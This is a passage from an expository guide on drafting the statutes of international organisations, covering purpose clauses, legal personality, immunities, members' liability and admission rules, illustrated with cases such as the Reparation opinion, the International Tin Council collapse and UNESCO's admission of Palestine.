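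In the International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996), the majority said that the WHO could take only preventive steps within its listed functions. It noted that WHO experts had written in 1987 that it was not their role to outline the political steps needed to remove the threat of nuclear war. The general power at the end of the list did not allow other steps, because it too had to serve health work and could not extend the WHO's field.

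The majority's second reason was that specialised agencies have their own sectors, while the use of force and disarmament belong to the United Nations itself. Without this division, any agency could take up the legality of a weapon by showing that the weapon might harm its work. This reasoning matters for any body that will join the UN system. The judges also refused to treat the assembly's vote as settling the matter, because a majority of members can follow every rule of procedure and still adopt a resolution outside the organisation's powers.

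On the same day, the International Court of Justice agreed in *Legality of the threat or use of nuclear weapons* (1996) to answer a very similar question from the General Assembly, which may ask for an opinion on any legal question. The subject was therefore suitable for a court, but the WHO was the wrong body to raise it.

Three judges dissented, for reasons set out in the United Nations summary of the case. Mohamed Shahabuddeen thought the majority had misread the question, and that the WHO wanted to know only whether a member that used nuclear weapons would break its obligations under the WHO Constitution. Christopher Weeramantry argued that a health authority has to plan ahead, and that the WHO had as much reason to ask about the legality of a cancer-causing weapon as about that of a cancer-causing drug. Abdul Koroma stressed that the WHO worked mainly in preventive medicine, and wondered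 whether the Court had found the substance of the question too embarrassing to answer.

Shahabuddeen's objection is the hardest to dismiss, because the question did mention the WHO Constitution. The majority replied that the WHO could not ask what its Constitution meant on matters outside its functions, but the dissenters disputed that this matter was outside them. Shigeru Oda, who voted with the majority, recalled that the WHO's Legal Counsel had repeatedly warned the assembly that it lacked the competence to ask.

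Speciality does not require a narrow reading of every function. The Court quoted its predecessor's opinion on the European Commission of the Danube, a body that managed shipping on the river. That commission had only the functions its statute gave it, but could exercise them "to their full extent" unless the statute restricted it. A drafter who wants an organisation to be able to question the legality of members' conduct should therefore list this as a function, because a general power at the end of the list is unlikely to be enough.

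### The IAEA's double mandate

Article II of the IAEA Statute gives the agency two tasks. It must try to speed up and increase atomic energy's contribution to "peace, health and prosperity" throughout the world. It must also ensure, "so far as it is able", that its assistance is not used for military purposes. The second task is narrower, since it covers only assistance that the agency provides, requests, supervises or controls.

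The combination dates from December 1953, when President Eisenhower proposed to the General Assembly an agency that would receive nuclear material from the powers' stockpiles and put it to civilian use.

Critics object that civilian and military programmes need many of the same materials and skills, so an agency that spreads nuclear technology makes its own inspectors' work harder. Inspectors cannot take back what an engineer has learned. Critics also see a conflict of interest, since an organisation that wants nuclear power to grow has a reason to play down bad news about it. Some governments have acted on that concern at home. In 1974, the US Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission and gave regulation to a separate body. In 2012, after the Fukushima accident, Japan moved its nuclear regulator out of the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

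Defenders reply that many countries accept inspection in return for promotion. A country with no nuclear industry would have had little reason to join a pure inspectorate, and the Statute requires the agency to keep the special needs of "under-developed areas" in mind. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty rests on a similar exchange. The comparison with national regulators is also imperfect, because the IAEA does not license reactors. Its assistance also gives it some leverage. In 2007 its board suspended more than 20 aid projects in Iran after the Security Council imposed sanctions.

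Iraq is the most awkward case for the defenders, but it is better evidence of weak inspection powers than of a bias towards nuclear power. During the 1980s IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites while the government ran a secret weapons programme, whose extent became clear only after the 1991 Gulf War. The inspectors missed it mainly because they checked only the material that Iraq had declared. In 1997 the agency's board approved a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access.

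The double mandate has remained workable partly because a short clause in Article III lets the agency apply safeguards, which are checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, to any of a state's nuclear activities if that state asks. When the Non-Proliferation Treaty later required its members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all their nuclear material, the IAEA could take on the work without amending its Statute. Drafters who have to combine two tasks could include a similar clause. They could also state which task prevails when the two conflict, which the IAEA Statute does not do.

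### Clauses that forbid something

A purpose clause can also exclude activities. According to CERN (2017), the laboratory's founders wanted to restore Europe's leading position in science and encourage peaceful collaboration after the Second World War. Article II of its convention provides that the organisation "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or make them generally available. The original text, printed in the British foreign ministry's treaty series, has the same wording (FCDO, 1960).

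CERN's duty to publish probably does more to enforce its ban on military work than any inspection could, because a government has little reason to place secret weapons research in a laboratory that must publish its results. But the ban covers only CERN's own work, so weapons designers elsewhere can still read its papers.

The ban in the World Bank's Articles of Agreement, negotiated in 1944, requires more judgement. Article IV, Section 10 forbids the Bank to interfere in a member's political affairs or to let a member's political character influence its decisions, for which "only economic considerations" are relevant. The clause protected borrowers from political demands and helped the Bank's management resist pressure from powerful governments. But the Bank also cited it in 1966 when it lent to Portugal and South Africa, although the General Assembly had asked UN agencies to withhold help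 from both because of colonial rule and apartheid.

By the end of the 1980s, the Bank's staff had seen many projects fail because of bad government. In 1990 its general counsel, Ibrahim Shihata, advised that the Bank could take governance into account where it had a direct economic effect. The Bank could help reform a civil service or public accounts, for instance, but could not favour one form of government over another. In 1996 the Bank's president, James Wolfensohn, spoke of the "cancer of corruption", and the Bank began to treat corruption as an economic problem. The members never amended the clause, but a later general counsel, Roberto Dañino, applied similar reasoning to human rights in 2006.

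This reinterpretation let the Bank deal with the theft of money it had lent for projects such as roads. But almost every political question has economic effects, so it is now hard to know where the limit lies. When the Bank stopped new lending to Uganda in 2023 because of a law against homosexuality, it argued that the law could exclude people from the projects it financed. Uganda's president accused it of coercion. The Bank resumed lending in 2025.

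The founders of the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, created in 1990 to help former communist countries, avoided much of this argument by writing a political condition into its purpose. The bank is to help countries committed to multiparty democracy, pluralism and market economics.

### Too narrow, too broad or without means

A narrow purpose clause keeps an organisation to its task, but can force members to renegotiate when the task changes. CERN's 1953 convention provided for a single laboratory, at Geneva. In the 1960s physicists wanted a much larger accelerator. According to a paper of the Belgian Chamber of Representatives, unstable ground and the size of the site, 20 square kilometres, ruled out building it next to the existing machine. CERN's council preferred a second laboratory to a second organisation, so it had to amend the convention.

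The council recommended the amendment in December 1967. Every member state had to accept it, and it entered into force only in January 1971. By then, engineers had worked out how to build the accelerator underground beside the Geneva laboratory after all, and the council approved that plan in February 1971. The amended CERN convention describes particular machines and their energies, but it allows "any other programme" within the organisation's field if two thirds of all member states approve. CERN later built the Large Hadron Collider without another amendment.

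An organisation with a broad clause can easily start new work but has difficulty refusing it. Article 2 of the WHO Constitution does not rank its 22 functions, so members have to set priorities through the budget. When donors give money for particular projects, they set the priorities instead. By 2020 members' regular dues covered less than a fifth of the WHO's budget, and in 2022 its assembly agreed to raise that share over the following years. The broad clause only partly explains donors' influence, since many governments would want control over their donations anyway. The WHO Constitution partly addresses the problem by requiring the Executive Board to submit to the assembly a general programme of work for a fixed period. This requirement lets members change their priorities without amending the statute.

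The third kind of failure is an aim that no organ has the means to pursue. The UN Charter makes respect for human rights one of the organisation's purposes, and people all over the world sent complaints to the United Nations. In 1947 its Commission on Human Rights concluded that it had "no power to take any action" on them. The commission could study and draft, and it produced the Universal Declaration of Human Rights the following year. But governments did not authorise it to examine serious violations in particular countries until 1967. Implied powers helped little, because the governments on the commission did not want to claim them.

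### A short test for a draft

Negotiators can test a purpose clause by listing several things that people are likely to ask of the organisation in its first ten years, including some that its founders would want it to refuse. They can then put these questions to the draft:

1. Does the purpose exclude anything? If every request on the list fits, the clause will not help anyone to set priorities.
2. Which function covers each request that the organisation should accept, and which organ may carry it out? If there is no answer, the drafters should add the function or drop the aim.
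3. Does the text name a problem or a particular technology? Details that may soon be out of date belong in a programme that the council or plenary can change.
4. If two purposes conflict, which prevails, and who decides?
5. Could an outsider tell whether the organisation had broken each prohibition? A ban on secret research is easier to check than a ban on political motives.
6. Does any power to inspect, to charge members or to seek a court's opinion depend on implication? Members will contest these powers first, so the statute should either grant them or exclude them in plain words.

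## Giving the body legal personality, immunities and responsibility for its acts

An organisation works under two kinds of law, so it needs legal personality in both. Personality in international law lets it make treaties with states and bring claims against them. Personality in national law lets it rent an office, hire staff, open a bank account and sue a supplier. Having one does not guarantee the other, so a body that signs treaties with governments may still be unable to sue over an unpaid bill in a local court because no rule there allows it to.

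### Why the usual clause covers only national law

Article 104 of the UN Charter gives the United Nations, in each member's territory, "such legal capacity as may be necessary for the exercise of its functions". Article XV of the IAEA Statute is almost the same, but also covers immunities. The International Law Commission explains that such a clause obliges members to recognise the organisation's personality in their own legal systems. The organisation's personality in international law does not depend on the clause. In a 1999 case about the European University Institute, Italy's Court of Cassation similarly held that such a clause gives an organisation personality only under the national law of the contracting states.

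The UN Charter's drafters deliberately left out international personality. They thought it would follow from the Charter as a whole, and they did not want to suggest they were creating a super-state. Legal capacity under national law needed an express clause because judges and land registries look for a written rule. Some later treaties cover both. Article 4 of the 1998 Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, gives the court international legal personality and national legal capacity.

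### The Bernadotte case

This omission in the Charter soon mattered. On 17 September 1948, gunmen in Jerusalem killed Count Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator in Palestine, and Colonel André Sérot, a French officer serving as a UN observer. Israel, which was not yet a UN member, controlled the part of the city where they were killed. *Cablegram dated 27 September 1948 from Ralph Bunche* (Bunche, 1948) described a planned attack on the mediator and on the UN's authority in Palestine.

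In *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the International Court of Justice answered two questions from the General Assembly. The first was whether the United Nations could claim compensation from the responsible government, both for the UN's own losses and for those of the victims or their families. The second was how such a claim would fit with one by the victim's own country.

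The judges first defined the capacity to bring an international claim as access to the methods that states use against each other, such as protest, negotiation and, where both sides consent, a tribunal. Only an international person has that capacity, and the text of the Charter did not settle whether the UN was one.

The International Court of Justice therefore inferred the UN's legal personality from its structure and activities. The UN had its own organs and tasks, and its members had to assist it and carry out the Security Council's decisions. It had also become a party to treaties, including one with its members on its immunities. The Court concluded that the UN could not do all this without "a large measure of international personality". It added that this did not make the UN a state or give it the same rights as one.

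Personality alone did not prove that the UN could bring this claim, because an organisation's rights depend on its purposes and functions. The judges reasoned that the UN could not do its work if 58 or more foreign ministries had to act together every time someone injured it. They held unanimously that it could claim for its own losses.

The judges decided by eleven votes to four that the UN could claim compensation for the victims' losses, although the Charter does not mention such a power. The majority held that the power was implied because UN staff work in dangerous places, and an agent who had to depend on his own government for protection might not act independently of it. Green Hackworth, who dissented, objected that courts should not freely imply powers that the Charter does not express. On the General Assembly's last question, the majority found no rule that gave priority to a claim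 by either the UN or the victim's country, but the government responsible would not have to pay twice for the same damage.

All of this assumed that the responsible state was a UN member. The judges extended it to non-members in a single sentence, where they held that fifty states, the vast majority of those then existing, could create a body with "objective international personality, and not merely personality recognized by them alone".

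Israel joined the United Nations a month later and paid $54,628 in June 1950. Its foreign minister's letter, published by the UN as *Letter dated 14 June 1950 from the Minister for Foreign Affairs* (1950), did not accept all of the UN's legal arguments. Bernadotte's widow made no claim. JTA's *Israel Pays Reparations to U.N. in Death of French Observer* reports that Israel also repaid $25,000 that the UN had given Sérot's widow, and paid $575 that the UN claimed for his 89-year-old father. Israel's payments therefore covered both an injury to the UN and a loss to a victim's family, though Israel never conceded the legal theory behind the claims.

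### Founders' will or objective existence

Lawyers disagree about why an organisation is an international person. According to the will theory, its founders make it one, either expressly or by giving it tasks that it could not perform without personality. According to the objective theory, associated with the Norwegian lawyer Finn Seyersted, a body becomes a person once it has organs that take decisions in its own name and that no single state controls, and the founders' intention is not decisive. The 1949 opinion partly supports both theories, since it found that the UN "was intended to exercise and enjoy, and is in fact exercising and enjoying" the functions of an international person.

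The difference matters most for a body with few members. If five states create a body and a sixth state's navy damages its equipment, the sixth state can refuse to deal with the body under the will theory, because it never recognised it, but must answer the claim under the objective theory. The Court's statement about fifty states does not cover a body founded by five, and the Court never said how many founders would be enough. The International Law Commission nevertheless reads the Court's opinions as favouring objective personality, and sees no need to ask whether an injured state had recognised the organisation.

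In practice, a small organisation can avoid arguments over whether non-members must accept its legal personality by signing agreements with the non-members that matter to it. A state that makes a treaty with an organisation can hardly deny afterwards that the organisation exists.

### Suing in a country that never joined

National courts ask the narrower question of whether their own law recognises the organisation. Twenty Arab states and Palestine set up the Arab Monetary Fund in Abu Dhabi by a 1976 treaty to which Britain was not a party. The Fund accused its former director-general, Jawad Hashim, of stealing about $50 million, and sued him and several banks in England. The Court of Appeal threw out the claim by two votes to one, holding that the Fund had no capacity to sue.

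In *Arab Monetary Fund v. Hashim and Others* (1991), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, restored the case. Lord Templeman agreed that a treaty cannot create a legal person in English law unless Parliament acts. But the United Arab Emirates had turned the Fund's founding treaty into national law by decree in 1977, and English courts have recognised foreign corporations since at least 1728, when the Dutch West India Company won a case. The defendants replied that, if so, 21 founders must have created 21 separate funds. Lord Templeman found this fanciful, since there was one head office, one board and one director-general. The Fund also had more than $235 million on deposit in London, and that money had to have an owner.

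The solution was practical, but it makes the organisation's standing depend on the law of one member. That is dangerous if the members fall out, as happened in *Westland Helicopters Ltd v Arab Organisation for Industrialisation* (1995), a Queen's Bench Division case. Egypt, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had created a joint arms manufacturer. After Egypt made peace with Israel in 1979, the other three declared the organisation liquidated, while Egypt passed laws to keep it going. The judge held that international law, not Egyptian law, governed the organisation's constitution, so Egyptian legislation could not by itself settle which body was the real one. The statute of an organisation with few members should state who can dissolve it and who then controls its property.

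### The collapse of the International Tin Council

Separate legal personality protects members as well as the organisation, sometimes at the expense of outsiders. Under a series of treaties, countries that produced or used tin tried to keep its price within a fixed range. Their organisation, the International Tin Council in London, bought tin for a reserve when the price was low and sold it when the price was high. In the early 1980s it kept buying in a weak market, increasingly on credit, and it ran out of money in October 1985. Mallory (1990), in *Conduct Unbecoming*, puts its liabilities to banks and metal brokers at £900 million.

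The Council's 24 members, 23 states and the European Economic Community, did not rescue it. In March 1986 British ministers told the UK Parliament that Britain would not take over the debts alone, and deplored that some other governments had refused to pay their share.

The creditors sued the members and lost in the House of Lords' *Australia & New Zealand Banking Group Ltd., et al. v. Australia* (1989). They put forward four arguments:

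- **The Council was only a name under which governments traded together.** The judges replied that a British order of 1972 had given it "the legal capacities of a body corporate", which made it a separate person.
- **English law made the members liable alongside the Council.** Lord Templeman answered that only the parties to a contract are liable on it, unless Parliament provides otherwise.
- **International law made members guarantee an organisation's debts unless its treaty clearly excluded this.** He found no plausible evidence of such a rule. A British court could not have enforced it in any case, because Parliament had not made the tin treaty part of British law.
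- **The Council had signed contracts as the members' agent.** The judges held that the 1972 order let it contract on its own account.

Lord Justice Nourse had taken the third argument more seriously, dissenting in the Court of Appeal's *J.H. Rayner Ltd. v. Dept. of Trade* (1989) on whether members could be liable for debts the Council failed to pay. In the House of Lords, Lord Griffiths agreed with the result but thought the creditors had suffered "a grave injustice". He wanted the governments that had paid for the tin reserve to cover the debts in proportion to their contributions, though he said that only diplomacy could achieve this.

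The members settled in December 1989 for £182.5 million, against claims of £513 million, and admitted no liability. Mallory has limited sympathy for the banks. They had demanded tin worth 125 per cent of their loans as security, so they evidently knew that they were not lending to governments. At least five had also left out the arbitration clause that the Council's agreement with Britain entitled them to, so they could not overcome the Council's immunity from suit.

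The treaty was also at fault. The tin agreement that first allowed the Council to borrow, in 1961, provided that consuming countries would have no obligation for loans secured on the tin reserve. The creditors pointed out that the 1982 agreement had no clause limiting members' liability. Such a clause would have warned lenders, and a promise to cover the debts would have made members watch the borrowing more closely.

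### Immunities and headquarters agreements

Immunity stops national courts from hearing claims against an organisation. It mainly serves to prevent any one member, especially the host country, from using its courts to control what all the members have decided together. Article 105 of the UN Charter limits the UN's privileges and immunities to those "necessary for the fulfilment of its purposes". The article also protects staff and government representatives so that they can work independently.

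The word "necessary" is too vague for a judge or a customs officer to apply, so members usually settle the details in a separate treaty, as the UN's members did in a 1946 convention. A headquarters agreement with the host country covers matters such as taxes, visas, police access to the building and the organisation's status in local law. The fourth tin agreement required the host to conclude a headquarters agreement with the Council as soon as possible after the tin agreement entered into force.

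Founders have set immunity from suit at quite different levels:

| Organisation | Immunity from suit | What a claimant can do |
|---|---|---|
| United Nations | Complete, unless it waives immunity | Use the other means of settlement that the UN must provide for private-law disputes |
| International Monetary Fund | Complete, unless it waives immunity | Ask for a waiver or negotiate |
| World Bank | Partial | Sue in a country where the Bank has an office or has issued securities, unless the claimant is a member |
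| Arab Monetary Fund | Partial | Sue in the courts of the country where the head office is |
| Organization of American States, in the United States | Complete | Use the settlement procedures that it promised in return for its immunity |

### Two courts reconsider immunity

Since the 1990s, courts have more often considered whether people who cannot sue an international organisation because of its immunity have another remedy. Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy worked at the European Space Agency's operations centre in Germany but were formally employed by private companies. They asked German courts to recognise them as the agency's employees, but the courts upheld its immunity. In *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights found no breach of their right to a court. It considered whether they had "reasonable alternative means" to protect their rights to be a material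 factor, and noted that they could have gone to the agency's appeals board or sued the companies.

The ruling encouraged national judges to consider whether claimants had another way to pursue their claims. In 2009, Belgium's Court of Cassation refused immunity to the Western European Union, a defence organisation, because its internal staff tribunal was not independent enough. But in 2013, the human rights court ruled against families of Srebrenica massacre victims who had tried to sue the United Nations. It decided that the lack of any alternative did not by itself remove the UN's immunity, particularly over a peacekeeping mission that the Security Council had authorised.

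American courts have instead focused on the wording of a statute. In 2008 the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the part of the World Bank Group that finances private companies, lent $450 million for a coal-fired power plant in Gujarat, India. The IFC's own audit found its supervision of the project inadequate. Farmers, fishermen and a village sued the IFC in Washington over the pollution. The IFC relied on a 1945 law that gives international organisations the "same immunity" as foreign governments. Foreign governments had almost complete immunity in 1945, but since 1952 the United States has distinguished their public acts from their commercial ones.

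In *Jam v. International Finance Corp* (2019), the US Supreme Court held by seven votes to one that the immunity of international organisations had narrowed along with that of governments. The IFC had warned of a flood of foreign lawsuits against development banks. The majority thought this exaggerated, because the law set only a default and founders could write a different level of immunity into a charter, as the founders of the UN and the IMF had done.

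Howe (2019), in *Justices hold that international organizations do not have near-complete immunity*, noted that the villagers' prospects were still uncertain, and they later lost. A trial court dismissed the case in 2020 because the conduct at its core had taken place in India, not the United States. An appeals court agreed in 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again in 2022. But the narrower immunity has helped other claimants. In 2022 the same appeals court let Cuban doctors continue part of a suit against the Pan American Health Organization, which they alleged had earned fees by moving money through a Washington bank for a programme of forced medical labour in Brazil.

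### How wide should immunity be?

Supporters of wide immunity fear that each member's courts would apply their own law to a decision that many governments made together. A country that lost a vote could then contest the decision before a sympathetic judge. Damages would come out of budgets for vaccines or refugees, and fear of lawsuits might keep an organisation away from the places that need it most. Stephen Breyer, the dissenter in the IFC case, added that international organisations differ from foreign governments that engage in trade. A development bank lends money to carry out its public task, so an exception for commercial acts could expose most of its work to lawsuits.

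These reasons explain why an organisation should not have to appear in 190 national court systems, but not why an injured person should have no remedy. UN peacekeepers almost certainly brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and the epidemic killed nearly 10,000 people. The UN rejected the victims' claims without offering them a hearing, and an American appeals court upheld its immunity in 2016. The 1946 convention obliges the UN to provide ways of settling private-law disputes, but the judges held that its immunity did not depend on this.

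The American arrangement with the Organization of American States is a better model. According to a 1992 State Department letter cited by the US Supreme Court, the organisation received full immunity in exchange for assurances that it would provide ways to settle the disputes for which a foreign government could be sued. A statute can go further and make immunity conditional on an independent procedure. National courts would then have little to do unless the organisation failed to set up the procedure or ignored its rulings.

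### Who answers for harm

Immunity affects where a victim can bring a claim but does not determine whether the organisation did anything wrong. The International Law Commission made this distinction in its 2011 articles on responsibility. An organisation is responsible when it breaches an international obligation through its organs or agents, including people it does not pay. If a government lends it soldiers or inspectors but keeps some authority over them, the organisation is responsible for the conduct it effectively controls.

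Under the 2011 articles, membership alone does not make a state responsible for an organisation's wrongful act. A member may be responsible if it helps or coerces the organisation to commit one, or uses the organisation to avoid one of the member's obligations. It may also be responsible if it accepted responsibility towards the injured party, or led that party to rely on it. Under Article 40, members must give the organisation the means to meet its obligations, but only as far as the organisation's rules require, so the article would have done little for the International Tin Council's creditors.

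The articles are not a treaty, and the Commission warned that it had little practice to work from. The French jurist Alain Pellet criticises it for following the rules for states too closely, since organisations "are definitely not states". Even where a member is liable in principle, a claimant may not find a court to hear the case. The British jurist Rosalyn Higgins noted that member states can plead their own immunity. In *Maclaine Watson and Co Ltd v. Department of Trade and Industry* (1988), the Court of Appeal said that this defence would have failed in the tin litigation because the contracts were commercial.

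Founders do better to settle members' liability themselves, because the general law is so uncertain. Many exclude it. Under Article 48 of the Arab Monetary Fund's agreement, members are not responsible for the Fund's debts beyond the limits the agreement sets. The 2010 cocoa agreement limits members' liability to their contributions and treats anyone who deals with the organisation as knowing this. That provision is useful because, as the International Law Commission points out, an organisation's rules do not in themselves bind non-members. Repeating the limit in every contract is safer.

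Other founders share the liability. The World Bank's members have paid in only part of their capital, and must pay more, up to the full amount, if the Bank cannot meet its obligations. This caps each member's risk and lets the Bank borrow cheaply. The 1972 convention on damage by space objects goes further. If an organisation that has accepted it causes such damage, the members that are parties to the convention are jointly and severally liable with the organisation. The claimant must go to the organisation first, and can turn to the members if the organisation has not paid the agreed or awarded sum within six months.

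A full exclusion of liability is reasonable for a body that publishes statistics, because such a body is unlikely to hurt anyone and governments will join more readily. The exclusion is hard to defend for a body that borrows heavily or handles dangerous material, because outsiders would bear the risk of decisions they had no part in and members would have less reason to supervise the staff.

### Bodies without a personality of their own

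Bodies created by the UN General Assembly, such as UNICEF and UNEP, normally need no clauses on personality, immunity or responsibility. They act through the UN's legal personality and share its immunity, and the UN is responsible for their wrongful acts. They can therefore start work at once under arrangements that governments already know. But a serious claim against one of these bodies is a claim against the UN, so the UN's lawyers will want a say in how the body handles risk.

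The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) cannot rely on a parent in this way. It grew out of a series of conferences under the 1975 Helsinki Final Act, which its signatories chose not to make a treaty. The participating states renamed the OSCE an organisation from 1995, but stated that the new name did not change its status. In 2007 negotiators agreed the text of a convention on its legal personality and immunities, but the participating states did not adopt it. Russia wanted a founding charter as well, and the United States opposed one.

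The OSCE could have legal personality without a founding treaty, since OPEC was also founded without one, but its 57 participating states have never agreed that they meant to create a legal person. A lawyer who follows the will theory can therefore doubt that it is one. A follower of the objective theory would point to its secretariat, field missions and 2017 headquarters agreement with Austria as evidence that it is. The OSCE has to arrange its status country by country, and its staff have stronger protection in some places than in others.

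### What the clause should say

A drafter can avoid most of these disputes by covering the following points in the statute or in a protocol that members ratify with it:

- **International personality.** State it in a separate sentence, and add the power to make treaties and bring claims.
- **National capacity.** Require every member to let the organisation make contracts, own property and go to court, and set a date by which national law must allow this. A body that held AI models or chips would need clear title to them.
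- **Headquarters.** Name the organ that negotiates with the host country, and require an agreement before the main work starts.
- **Immunity.** Set the level in plain words, list any exceptions, such as traffic accidents or commercial loans, and say who can waive it and when they must.
- **Claims.** Give staff, contractors and injured outsiders an independent tribunal or arbitration, require an arbitration clause in every contract, and provide insurance or a fund to pay awards.
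- **Borrowing.** Forbid it, or set a ceiling that only a vote of the members can raise.
- **Members' liability.** Exclude it, cap it or share it by a fixed formula, and require staff to tell lenders and contractors which rule applies.
- **Winding up.** Say who can dissolve the organisation, who pays its remaining debts and who receives its property.

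## Deciding who may join, who may take part and what members owe

A statute must settle who the members are before its rules on members' debts can make sense. Founders have to decide which states are eligible, who admits them, what non-members may do and how much each member pays. These choices affect one another. In 2011, for example, UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, lost more than a fifth of its dues because of a vote on admission.

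### Eligibility and admission

Some statutes open membership to any state, while others limit it to the UN family, to a region or to states that meet a standard. Eligibility wording usually matters less than the majority needed to admit a new member. The table compares Article 4 of the UN Charter and Articles 3 to 6 of the WHO Constitution with Article IV of the IAEA Statute, Article III of CERN's convention and Article 16 of the OECD's *Text of the Convention on the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development* (1960). The OECD, based in Paris, is a group of mostly rich democracies that compare and coordinate their economic policies.

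| | Who may become a member | Who admits a newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| UN | Peace-loving states that accept the Charter's obligations and are able and willing to carry them out | General Assembly, by two thirds, after a Security Council recommendation that any permanent member can veto |
| WHO | Any state | Nobody, if the state belongs to the UN; otherwise the assembly, by simple majority |
| IAEA | Any state able and willing to carry out its obligations | General Conference, on the recommendation of the Board of Governors |
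| OECD | Any government prepared to assume the obligations of membership | Council, unanimously |
| CERN | Any state, although the purpose is collaboration among European states | Council, unanimously |

Any UN member can join the WHO without anyone's approval, and almost all have. The OECD is nearly as open on paper, but any member can veto an applicant, and it had 35 members in 2017.

The OECD's convention contains no standard for candidates, so the members later wrote one as policy. Under the *Framework for the Consideration of Prospective Members* (2017), they ask whether a country is like-minded, whether it is a significant player, whether both sides would benefit and how its entry would affect the balance of members. The secretariat collects evidence, such as the country's progress towards the OECD's codes on investment and bribery and at least one completed peer review of its policies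 by other governments. The Council then decides whether to open talks, later what the candidate must do, and finally whether to invite it to join.

Members can revise such a policy without amending the treaty, but candidates cannot hold members to it because the final decision rests on the members' judgement. Any member can also block a candidate for reasons of its own. Cyprus applied in 1995 and blames a Turkish veto for the failure of its application. Article 16 of the convention offers a partial remedy by allowing the Council to let a member abstain in a particular case, but the Council must agree unanimously, so the objecting member has to agree too.

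An organisation founded for one region may still admit members from outside it. The purpose clause of CERN's convention refers to "European States", but the admission clause has no geographical limit. In 2010 CERN's council opened membership to countries outside Europe, and Israel became a full member in 2014.

Where two organs decide on admission, as in the UN and the IAEA, the smaller one can screen applicants. If its members quarrel, it can also block all admissions, as happened at the UN within two years of its founding.

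### The 1948 opinion on admission to the United Nations

By 1947 the Cold War had blocked the admission procedure in the Security Council. The Soviet Union vetoed applicants such as Ireland and Portugal, while Western members and their supporters denied Soviet allies such as Albania the seven votes they needed. That autumn the Soviet Union offered to support Italy and Finland, but only if the Council also accepted Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether a member could lawfully attach such a condition to its vote.

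In *Conditions of Admission of a State to Membership in the United Nations* (1948), the International Court of Justice held by nine votes to six that a member could not make its consent to an admission depend on conditions outside Article 4 of the Charter. Article 4 requires an applicant to be a state, be peace-loving, accept the Charter's obligations, be able to carry them out and be willing to do so. The majority held that these five conditions are exhaustive. It reasoned that they would lose their significance if members could add others, and that the drafters would have chosen different words if they had wanted to allow this. The Security Council was bound by these conditions even though it is a political organ, because a political organ must still respect the treaty that created it. The Soviet offer to support Italy's admission if Bulgaria was also admitted failed this test, since Italy's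 fitness had nothing to do with Bulgaria's. Members had to consider every application separately and on its merits.

The majority still left governments plenty of room. It called the five conditions "very wide and very elastic" and let members consider any factor that they could reasonably and in good faith connect with them. It also accepted that nobody can control a government's private reasons for its vote. A government that dislikes an applicant can therefore vote against it and say that it doubts the applicant is peace-loving. Four of the dissenters argued in a joint opinion that the conditions were a minimum, and that members could weigh wider political considerations as long as they acted in good faith. This reading fits the text less well but better describes what governments went on to do.

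Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, won nine of the Security Council's eleven votes later in 1948, but the Soviet veto blocked its admission, according to a New Zealand government report in the National Library of New Zealand. The General Assembly then tried to find a way around the Council by asking the International Court of Justice whether the Assembly could admit a state without the Council's recommendation. The Court issued a procedural order, *Competence of the General Assembly for the Admission of New Members* (1949), and replied in March 1950 that the Assembly could not.

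The deadlock ended with the kind of bargain that the Court had condemned in its 1948 opinion. On 14 December 1955 the United Nations admitted sixteen states, among them Italy, Finland, Bulgaria, Hungary, Romania and Ceylon. Governments complied in form by voting on each state separately, but everyone knew that the votes depended on one another. Japan had been in the original package, but Nationalist China vetoed Mongolia, the Soviet Union vetoed Japan in return, and Japan had to wait another year.

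A list of admission conditions can therefore limit the reasons that members give in public, but it has little effect on how they vote. Founders who want admission to depend on merit should avoid giving anyone a veto over it.

### When statehood is in dispute

"Any state" is a simple formula until an applicant appears whose statehood some members deny. Drafters have three main ways of handling this.

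Drafters can write "all states" and leave the depositary, the government or official who keeps the treaty and receives ratifications, to decide which entities count as states. The UN Secretary-General, who is depositary for hundreds of treaties, does not want to make that decision and follows the General Assembly's practice instead.

Drafters can also rely on decisions that other organisations have already made. Under the Vienna formula, a treaty is open to members of the United Nations, of any specialised agency or of the IAEA, and to parties to the statute of the International Court of Justice. *Amendments to the Constitution* of the European Commission for the Control of Foot-and-Mouth Disease uses a version of the formula for European states, which also need a two-thirds vote. The formula saves a new organisation from arguing over who is eligible, but an applicant admitted to one agency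 becomes eligible for many others. In 1984 the WHO admitted the Cook Islands, which govern themselves in association with New Zealand and do not belong to the United Nations. The UN's lawyers later treated that vote as settling that the islands could join treaties open to all states.

The third way is to avoid the word "state". The World Trade Organization admits any "separate customs territory" that runs its own trade relations. Taiwan joined on that basis in 2002, just after China, under a name that lists its customs areas. This approach works when the organisation deals with something a territory can control whatever its legal status, but it would work less well for a body whose members promise not to use force.

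The voting rule can matter as much as the formula for who may join. Kosovo joined the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in 2009. Votes there depend largely on members' financial contributions, and Kosovo's supporters held most of the votes. In 2015 it applied to UNESCO, where each state has one vote, and was rejected because it received 92 votes in favour and 50 against when it needed 95 in favour.

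### Palestine and UNESCO

Palestine applied to the United Nations in September 2011, but the Security Council could not agree on a recommendation. Ardi Imseis, a law professor critical of how the UN handled this application, calls universality a foundation of the organisation (Imseis, in *On membership of the United Nations and the State of Palestine*). UNESCO offered an easier route because no government has a veto there. UN members have a right to join UNESCO, and its General Conference can admit any other state by two thirds of those voting, on the recommendation of its Executive Board. On 31 October 2011 the conference admitted Palestine by 107 votes to 14, with 52 abstentions.

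Two American laws then applied automatically. A 1990 law bars US funding for any UN body that gives the Palestine Liberation Organization the same standing as a member state, and a 1994 law bars it for any UN body that admits as a full member a group without "the internationally recognized attributes of statehood". The president could not make an exception to either. The United States had been paying 22 per cent of UNESCO's dues, roughly $80 million a year, and it withheld a payment of about $60 million due that November.

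UNESCO froze hiring, cut programmes and appealed for donations. The United States had been out of UNESCO from 1985 to 2003. It lost its vote in the conference in 2013 because of its arrears and left again at the end of 2018. It rejoined in 2023, after Congress allowed an exception, owing more than $600 million. It has since given notice of a third withdrawal, which takes effect at the end of December 2026.

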